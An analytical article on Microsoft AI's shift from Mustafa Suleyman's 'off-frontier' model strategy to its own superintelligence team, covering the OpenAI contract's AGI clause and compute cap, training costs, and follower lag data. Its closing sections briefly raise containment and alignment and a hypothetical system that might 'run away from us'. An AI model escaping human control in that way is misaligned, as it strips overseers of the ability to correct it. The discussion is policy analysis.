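# Mustafa Suleyman's "off-frontier" strategy and Microsoft's turn to its own frontier models

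## What Microsoft could build under its earlier OpenAI deal

Mustafa Suleyman has led Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own AI models under the prefix MAI, since March 2024. In April 2025 he said it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the best ones, an approach he called "off-frontier". In October 2025 Microsoft signed a new agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that allowed it to pursue human-level AI on its own. In November Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. Microsoft may have changed its mind in those seven months, gained a freedom it had lacked, or continued much the same strategy under a more ambitious name. Choosing between these explanations requires first examining the old contract, because a company that isn't allowed to build the best models has a reason to praise slightly older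 ones, whatever its managers privately think.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world at a given date. A model can lose this status within months if competitors release better ones.

Language models learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until they predict very large amounts of text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, from the first adjustment to the last. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a typical language model with a simple rule,

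C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. By this rule a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

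The term FLOPS, with a capital S, causes confusion because it usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. In *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, an article for Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the limit in Microsoft's contract first as a number of calculations per second and, in the next sentence, as a rough measure of cumulative computing. Only the second description fits a limit on the size of a model. A developer could get around a speed limit by training for longer on slower machines, but a limit on total computing stays the same regardless of training time or the number of chips.

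A large training run is expensive because it occupies thousands of chips for months. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimated that the first large cluster Microsoft built for OpenAI, in Iowa, holds about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, a plausible figure, the cluster performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and needs about three months to train the model in the example above. At an assumed rent of $1.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $80 million. That covers one successful run and excludes the researchers, the data and the many smaller experiments that come before it.

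Later clusters were far larger. The same analysts put the Arizona site at about 130,000 chips in four buildings. They put a single building of Microsoft's Fairwater design at more than 150,000 chips of a much newer type, drawing around 300 megawatts, as much as 200,000 American households. Training at that scale requires committing to land, power and construction years in advance.

### How Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI

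OpenAI was a Microsoft customer before it became a supplier. It began using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, in 2016, and by early 2018 some Microsoft executives had tired of the arrangement. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", according to emails that GeekWire found in documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

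Scott's view changed within about a year. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives, and their view prevailed. Microsoft had considered and rejected self-sufficiency, the ability to build the models it needs without depending on a supplier, six years before Suleyman's team made it a public goal.

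In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft also received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, and in January 2023 another $10 billion. This brought the total to about $13 billion, the figure also given in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In return, Microsoft could resell OpenAI's models to other businesses through Azure and use them in its own products, especially the Copilot assistants.

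Nadella testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it accepted that scarce computing power would go to OpenAI at the expense of its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. He called the decision a "one-way door" and spoke of "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he had already worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. His testimony suggests that even without any legal restrictions, Microsoft's researchers would have had to compete with OpenAI for Microsoft's chips.

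### AGI as a contract term

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about the definition. It mattered more to Microsoft and OpenAI than to most companies because their contracts attached legal consequences to the arrival of AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page contract of 2019, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's case, uses nearly the same words, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentioned licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, considers that phrase the first public trace of the arrangement. Microsoft was buying access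 to what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, with no claim to the AGI itself.

OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had been reached. If it did so, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* instead says that Microsoft would have kept the models it already had and risked losing only later ones.

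The 2023 investment brought a second test, "Sufficient AGI", based on profits instead of a comparison with human workers. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board found that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether it could. The Decoder puts Microsoft's share of those profits at the time at $92 billion, and Willison cites a total of about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors. A memo from January 2023, produced at the trial by Musk's lawyer, supports the first figure. In it, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return for Microsoft's board. The wording of the "Sufficient AGI" clause comes from press reports.

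The clause made it riskier for Microsoft to depend on OpenAI. A decision by OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's supply of new frontier models just when they had become most valuable. The contract also limited Microsoft's ability to develop a substitute, which is what an ordinary buyer would do in that position.

### The ban and the ceiling

Suleyman had the right background to build one. He had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and later Inflection AI, a startup that trained its own large language models. Microsoft hired him in March 2024 together with Karén Simonyan, now his chief scientist, and several of Inflection's other key researchers. He took charge of a new consumer AI unit that included Copilot.

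Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that until the autumn of 2025 Microsoft was "not allowed — by contract —" to pursue AGI or superintelligence independently. By his account, this was part of the 2019 bargain, under which OpenAI would build AGI and Microsoft would supply the chips and data centres in return for a licence to the results. The companies' statement on the new agreement, published by OpenAI in October 2025, lists among the changes that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that it lacked that right before. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) describe the earlier prohibition in similar terms.

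TechRepublic gave a narrower account, reporting that the contract stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. That would have left Microsoft free to try with its own research. The broad reading is more likely, because Suleyman mentioned no such exception and the October 2025 statement first grants Microsoft a general right to develop AGI independently, then covers AGI built from OpenAI's technology in a separate clause.

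Goldman and Kahn reported a second restriction, a cap on the compute Microsoft could use to train a model, which limited how large the model could be. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them in November 2025. VentureBeat's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026) repeats the point, but it relies on earlier coverage by Fortune and Axios and so adds little independent support. The evidence for the cap is therefore thinner than for the ban, since it consists of a press account and the on-the-record statement of an executive who was in a position to know. The companies' October 2025 statement mentions compute thresholds, but those are part of the new agreement and apply to models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology.

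Neither Fortune nor VentureBeat gives a number for the old compute ceiling, so it is unclear how much it restricted Microsoft. A ceiling well above the largest training runs of the day would have had little practical effect, while one below them would have ruled out most attempts at a frontier model. Because developers have increased the compute of their largest runs several-fold a year, a fixed limit that looked generous when the parties signed could have become restrictive two years later. Suleyman's complaint suggests that the limit had begun to constrain Microsoft, or that he expected it to.

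The compute ceiling probably affected daily work more than the ban on pursuing AGI did. Engineers can check a training run's operation count before it starts, but whether a team is "pursuing AGI" depends partly on intent, and no model Microsoft could have trained in 2024 would have met the contract's definition. Better methods can also improve a model without adding operations, so a developer under such a ceiling can still make progress by waiting, learning what has worked elsewhere and training a smaller model.

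The best-supported date for the ban's expected end is 2030, though it comes from press reports that rely on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder, gave that year based on unnamed sources, as did a person familiar with the matter quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI*. The Decoder also used 2030 when it covered the new agreement. The year 2032, which sometimes appears beside the ban, is when Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models expires under the October 2025 terms. Suleyman's April 2026 interview in VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* mentions 2032 only for the licence and the partnership, and gives no end date for the old ban.

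Microsoft still built models under the old agreement. When Bloomberg asked Suleyman how much he could have done without the new deal, he answered "a lot" and described his division up to then as a general-purpose AI developer. Microsoft already had a family of smaller, cheaper models called Phi, which it began after the failure of Arrakis, an OpenAI model meant to cut the cost of running products such as the Bing chatbot. But Business Insider names the old agreement as a big reason Microsoft's own model-building stayed narrow.

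### Microsoft's position in early 2025

By the start of 2025 Microsoft had carried out one of the largest construction programmes in the industry. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that between early 2023 and mid-2024 it leased far more data-centre capacity than the other big cloud companies combined. It then abruptly stopped signing new leases and slowed its own building. Much of what it had built or planned was for OpenAI, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was still under construction and was to serve OpenAI alone. Microsoft could fairly be described as having "many chips", but most of its largest clusters were training OpenAI's models.

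The licence let Microsoft use OpenAI's models, but Suleyman's team had trouble reproducing them. According to The Decoder, he complained for weeks that OpenAI was failing to meet its contractual obligations, and raised the issue with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI's selective sharing made it hard for Microsoft's researchers to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

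Suleyman's division had by then begun what he later called a "self-sufficiency effort", while Microsoft tried to extend its access to OpenAI's best work. Microsoft could already offer its customers a frontier model, so building its own would have been an expensive duplication, and the contract's ceiling may have made it impossible anyway. Staying a few months behind, as Suleyman recommended in April 2025, was therefore close to the only course open to him.

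## The argument for building models three to six months late

Suleyman explained his approach to CNBC on 4 April 2025, and NBC San Diego carried the report as *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. He said it was "cheaper to give a specific answer once you've waited" three or six months for others to reach the frontier. "We call that off-frontier." Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second" because the models need so much capital. Building the world's best model first would be "very, very expensive", he said, and it was "unnecessary to cause that duplication" when OpenAI was already doing the work. He said waiting also let his team concentrate on specific uses.

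In the same interview he called it "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft become self-sufficient in AI in the long term. He said he was thinking in periods of five and ten years, and that Microsoft would stay "deeply partnered" with OpenAI until at least 2030. Self-sufficiency is compatible with the off-frontier strategy, because a company could build all the models it uses even if they were a few months behind the best available.

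Some coverage made Suleyman sound more definite than he was. He said "maybe we don't develop the absolute frontier", but Windows Central's *Microsoft AI boss confirms development of "off-frontier" AI models* presents CNBC's summary, that Microsoft "is not pushing itself to build the most cutting-edge models", as part of his answer.

An off-frontier developer trains large general-purpose models itself and accepts that each one will only match what the leaders had three to six months earlier. This still takes a large cluster and a full research team. Microsoft was already reselling OpenAI's models and putting them in Copilot, which required no training of its own but depended on OpenAI continuing to supply them. It also released small language models such as Phi, some of which run on an ordinary PC, but these did not try to match the best models across the full range of tasks. Suleyman's phrase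 "a specific answer" makes the off-frontier approach slightly harder to distinguish from this work on small models, since it suggests models tuned to particular products, but a maker of small specialist models would have no reason to call itself a tight second.

Suleyman did not set out his reasoning step by step. Reconstructed from the interview, it needs four premises:

1. Matching a capability later costs much less than reaching it first.
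2. A partner's frontier model covers the gap in the meantime.
3. The intended products lose little from the lag.
4. A follower can hold its distance and need not fall further behind.

### How much waiting saves

The best data on falling costs come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, waiting three months divides the cost by about 1.9, and waiting six months divides it by about 3.6.

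The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and this is the period that matters to a close follower. The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder set.

| What gets cheaper | Factor per year | After three months | After six months |
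|---|---|---|---|
| A given score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| A given score, soon after a model first reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | 75 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| A correct answer, MATH 500 (cited in *The Price of Progress*) | 24.5 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| A correct answer, AIME 2024 (cited in *The Price of Progress*) | 3.23 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

All of these figures measure the cost of using a model, while Suleyman's claim was about the cost of building one. The prices also include the seller's profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition removes it, so part of the steep early fall may reflect shrinking margins rather than better technology.

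Cheaper chips would save a follower only a little on training. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same training run would cost about 10% less after three months and 18% less after six. Any larger saving has to come from better methods, which let a developer reach the same score with less training compute.

Such savings can be large. Epoch AI also scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and estimates their training compute where it can. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months later and scores 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute estimate speculative,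 and one pair of models is not enough to establish a rule. But the comparison is about training, so it supports Suleyman's claim more directly than the price of answers does.

The difference in cost, though, looks modest for a company of Microsoft's size. At the chip speed and rent assumed earlier for the Iowa cluster, the two runs would cost roughly $220 million and $20 million. Leading costs far more than one successful run, because the leader also pays for failed experiments and for enough chips to try again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers, which a follower must also do, so only part of it comes from being first.

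Training schedules limit how much a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. A large training run can take three months, preceded by data preparation and smaller tests and followed by more training and safety checks. A developer that wants to be only three months late must therefore start before the leader's model is public. A six-month lag lets it copy more and save more, but makes it a less tight second. Microsoft could partly get around this problem because it could see OpenAI's work before release, and Suleyman later described using preview versions of the best models for "in-house development".

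The leaders' own price cuts are also an objection to this argument. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier developers keep making any given level of performance cheaper to run. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to reach 75% on a PhD-level science test, and under 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. A company with a licence to OpenAI's models could collect much of that saving without training anything. Low cost is therefore a good reason to follow the frontier if Microsoft is going to build large models at all, but Microsoft needs another reason to build them, and the one given in the interview was self-sufficiency.

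### Relying on OpenAI in the meantime

Microsoft could build its own models late because Copilot's users did not have to wait for them to get new capabilities. OpenAI introduced o1, a model that takes time to reason before it answers, in September 2024, and within weeks Copilot had a similar feature called Think Deeper.

But OpenAI was also a rival, and Microsoft had added it to its list of competitors in July 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it was working with Oracle, another cloud company, on the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. On the day of the interview Microsoft announced that Copilot would remember facts about its users, which ChatGPT already did for 500 million people a week. Windows Central also mentions reports that Microsoft found GPT-4 too expensive and too slow for consumers. And the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI could have ended its supply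 of new models.

These are good reasons for Microsoft to build its own models, but they don't show that it needed the best ones. If it lost access to OpenAI's models, off-frontier models of its own would leave it three to six months behind rather than with nothing to sell. In normal times, its in-house models could handle the routine requests for which GPT-4 was too slow or costly, and OpenAI's could handle the rest. The protection would be weakest after a sudden large advance at OpenAI, the case that the AGI clause covered, because a few months' lag would matter most then.

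### What the products lose

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon, measured largely on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower can handle tasks 56% as long as the leader's if it is three months behind, and 31% as long if it is six months behind. If the leader manages 27-hour tasks, as the best public models now do, the follower manages tasks of about 15 hours at three months behind and 8.5 hours at six.

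The same lag leaves a follower less far behind when progress is slower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and estimated that the time horizon of closed models, those available only through their developers, doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a follower three months behind would have 69% of the leader's horizon, and one six months behind would have 47%.

Whether users notice the lag depends on the task. Mozilla concludes that the best open model and the best closed one are both good enough for tasks under eight hours. Much of what people ask of Copilot, such as summarising a meeting or drafting an email, would take a person minutes. For that work, a model that can work for 15 hours has no obvious disadvantage compared with one that can work for 27.

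The percentages are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put a follower three months behind at 53–59% of the leader's task length, and one six months behind at 28–35%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

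Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 and 41 times those the two companies observed. If that gap carries over to office work, many ordinary jobs are closer to the limit of what models can do than one would infer from Mozilla's eight hours, and a follower's models would fail at some jobs that the leader's can finish. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated trend, and with slower growth, each month of lag leaves a follower's models less far behind.

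A product's needs can change too. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so cheaper models are always catching up on tasks the best models could already do. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that demand for the most advanced models was growing far faster than demand for open-source ones. An assistant that was good enough in April could look poor by October if a competitor's could by then carry out a whole project.

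Cheaper models still have a market. The newsletter Interconnects, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expected open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, noted that total running costs were soaring even as the price per token fell, because developers were using many more tokens. A company with hundreds of millions of routine requests can save a lot of money by answering most of them with an efficient model. The case for a lag is therefore fairly strong for a consumer assistant but much weaker for coding agents, where customers pay for longer and harder tasks.

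### Whether a follower can keep its distance

A lag of three to six months is useful only if it doesn't grow to a year. The largest body of evidence on whether it stays that short comes from open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Most of their developers are followers in Suleyman's sense, by choice or not, and the models' release dates are public.

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open-weight model became available. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. In 2026 it was 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, 29 days after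 Moonshot published its weights. A developer that wants to stay within three months therefore has to release often, with each model well under three months behind at release.

Other measures give similar lags but disagree about the trend, though none shows the gap widening steadily. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and shows the gap shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months.

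These figures probably overstate how well any single company would do. They track whichever open model is best at the time, so a developer that falls behind drops out of the figures and another replaces it. Amazon, a large American cloud company, is a closer comparison to Microsoft than Moonshot is. Its Ergo model led the American open-weight field in December 2026 and was 175 days behind at release, near the six-month end of Suleyman's range. Some followers also train on the outputs of stronger models, a shortcut called distillation that Microsoft says it does not use.

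The more serious threat to a follower is that leaders now use AI to do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this had gone. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

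Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind continues at the old one. After a year, the follower is where the leader would have been after eight months at the old pace. The leader, moving twice as fast, reached that level in four months, so the lag has grown from four months to eight. Even if the follower sped up enough to stay four months behind, it would be missing twice as much progress, and its products would feel more dated than before.

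METR reports that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Interconnects suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, which the makers of downloadable models mostly cannot collect. Microsoft is better placed to collect it because it runs Copilot itself.

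Followers can also use AI in their research, and Microsoft's early access to partners' models should narrow the difference. The record up to December 2026 is mildly reassuring too, because the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro came after a year in which Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But Raschka's method compares only public models, and he notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If companies keep their best AI research assistants to themselves, the true gap could grow for some time before it appeared in any index of released models.

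### Choice or constraint

A simpler explanation for the strategy is that Microsoft had little choice. When Suleyman spoke to CNBC, the old contract's ban and its reported compute cap were still in force. He mentioned neither, but an executive whose company depended on a partner would have had good reason to talk about saving money and leave out the contract. Seven months later he complained about the cap, which would be odd if it had only stopped him from doing something he thought wasteful.

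Parts of the interview nevertheless suggest a real preference for building late. Leading would have been expensive and would have duplicated OpenAI's work, which were reasons to hold back under any contract as long as Microsoft kept getting OpenAI's models. The lag Suleyman described also does not look like the product of a compute cap alone. A fixed cap would tend to widen the lag as rivals' training runs grew, but he spoke of a steady three to six months and of staying close. On the other hand, "maybe we don't develop the absolute frontier" sounds tentative for a settled conviction, and a company that considers self-sufficiency "mission-critical" would normally want at least the option of building the best model.

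Suleyman made much the same case after the new agreement removed the ban. "There's actually an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier," he told Albergotti in the spring of 2026. Albergotti heard "a generous serving of cope" and thought Suleyman surely wanted to lead. The remark is still evidence that the contract wasn't the whole explanation, because Suleyman could have dropped the argument by then. It is weaker evidence that he would have chosen to follow if he had been free to lead in 2025, because Microsoft's models were still behind the best ones then, which again gave him a reason to praise that position.

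## The October 2025 agreement and the MAI Superintelligence Team

The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025 ended the ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI about five years before it was reportedly due to expire. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with any partner. It also kept its access to OpenAI's models, so it can both buy models and build its own. Suleyman called this a "best-of-both environment" when he spoke to Goldman and Kahn.

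### The terms that affect Microsoft's own models

The published terms set no size limit on models that Microsoft builds from its own research. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the models must stay under compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". The announcement gives no figure, and "size of systems" could mean either the number of chips in a cluster or the total operations in a training run.

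Like the old cap, these thresholds could become restrictive in time. If they were ten times the size of the largest training runs in October 2025, and developers kept increasing their runs fourfold a year, the largest runs would reach them in about 20 months, in mid-2027. Microsoft could then exceed the thresholds only with models built without OpenAI's technology, or after a declaration of AGI.

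It is also unclear what counts as using OpenAI's technology. The announcement does not say, for instance, whether training on the outputs of OpenAI's models would make a new model subject to the thresholds. That uncertainty gives Microsoft a legal reason to develop its MAI models separately. Hayden Field of The Verge, quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible*, described Microsoft as "perfectly within its legal rights" to use OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI, but those rights extend only up to the thresholds.

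If OpenAI declares that it has achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim, which protects Microsoft from a hasty or self-interested declaration. The announcement does not specify who sits on the panel, who chooses its members or what definition of AGI they apply.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. It includes models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, so OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research end sooner, when the panel verifies AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first. "Research" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and includes models kept for internal use. It excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft keeps its rights to those.

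OpenAI's methods are probably more useful than its weights to a company learning to train its own models, because they show how to make new models and not just run finished ones. Suleyman's researchers had struggled to get this knowledge from OpenAI. They now have at most five years to learn from it, and Microsoft has seven years to fall back on OpenAI's models. Suleyman said this longer access, which lasts until 2032, gives his team time to make its models leading technology, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Pursues AI Superintelligence Separate from OpenAI*, which relays The Wall Street Journal.

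The financial terms still tie the companies together. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion at the time, so it gains from OpenAI's success even when its own models trail. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI can therefore buy computing from other providers, which should ease the competition for Microsoft's chips, although the Azure purchases will still take up a lot of capacity.

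### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced in identical statements that they had changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

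Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take those last words to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. If they are right, the change was abrupt, because only two months earlier the companies had said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

Their reading is right about the payments and the exclusivity. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended both OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights. The payments now have a fixed end date, and Microsoft's rights are no longer exclusive. But under the October terms, verification of AGI would also end Microsoft's access to research methods, and the compute thresholds applied only until AGI was declared. The April announcement mentions neither provision. The thresholds may still apply, or they may have been removed with the rest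 of the clause.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to pursue AGI | Alone or with partners | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds | For models that use OpenAI's technology, until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel on AGI | Must verify OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
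| Access to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

The loss of exclusivity strengthened the case for in-house models because Microsoft could no longer rely on OpenAI's technology to set Azure apart. Amazon, which had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, could now sell the same models, as could other cloud companies.

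### From in-house expertise to a superintelligence team

Suleyman had started to describe a larger ambition before the contract allowed it. On 28 August 2025, Microsoft released two of its own models, and he said the company needed "the in-house expertise to create the strongest models in the world" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*). Less than five months earlier, he had recommended staying three to six months behind the frontier. The two positions are compatible, because a company can have the expertise to lead and still decide that leading costs too much. But a company content to follow permanently would have less need for that expertise.

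By Suleyman's later account, Microsoft had committed to the cost of frontier models well before August. In *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June 2026 interview on The Verge's Decoder podcast, he said "we sort of made the decision in the early part of last year", and that it had shaped the contract negotiations. He explained that OpenAI had expanded into consumer products, data centres and chips, and that Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party".

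If that date is right, Microsoft had decided to build frontier models at about the time Suleyman told CNBC that it might not. His argument for waiting would then have been an interim position for a company still negotiating its release. Executives often make a strategy look more planned in hindsight than it was, so there is reason for some caution about the account. But he had told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that the self-sufficiency effort was about a year old, which is roughly consistent with that date.

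Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement. He would lead it, with Simonyan as chief scientist and researchers Microsoft had hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the essay that introduced the team, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he set the goal of making it the best place anywhere to study and build AI. He told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a culture "focused on developing the absolute frontier", although he had said in April that Microsoft might leave that work to others.

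Suleyman expected Microsoft to take several years to be fully on that path. He told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models, which puts the first between November 2026 and November 2027.

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman calls the team's goal humanist superintelligence. In his essay, he describes superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance, and the humanist kind as AI that always serves people. He wants systems that address particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain, have restricted autonomy and remain subordinate to people. He puts avoiding harm ahead of speed.

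Suleyman favors narrower systems because he thinks they make two unsolved problems easier. The first is containment, which means keeping a system secure and under control. The second is alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He writes that a system that keeps improving itself would need both "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met can give a reassuring explanation of how to do that.

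Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses the patients described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges. He reports that it solved 85% of the cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at best, and that it ordered fewer expensive tests. He probably likes the example because people set the goal, a doctor can check the answer, and the system has no need to act on its own. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary medicine, because the journal selects unusually hard cases with known answers. In December 2025, he told Bloomberg that the work was in peer review and that clinical trials would follow.

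His other examples fit the definition less well. One, an AI companion for everyone that would help its user learn, work and feel supported, covers most of a person's life and can hardly count as a single domain. MAI-DxO falls far short of the definition of superintelligence that he gave Bloomberg, which was a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at everything. Specialisation was meant to reduce the control problem, but a system specialised enough to do so may not meet that definition, and one general enough to meet it would bring the problem back.

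He also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He has said that it would not release a superintelligence without containment and alignment. Taken literally, the requirement for proof is very demanding, since by his own account nobody knows how to provide it. Much therefore depends on who decides that a system might run away, and on what evidence. The essay raises the question of who should make that assessment but does not answer it.

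#### Less capability, but self-improvement too

Suleyman accepts that keeping humans in control may make AI models less capable. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) gives the example of language. AI models work internally with long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and Suleyman wants people to be able to control the models in words they understand, even if that makes them less capable. He called this "a very tough tradeoff". The tradeoff sounds smaller on the team's web page, where he defines its mission as building "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control".

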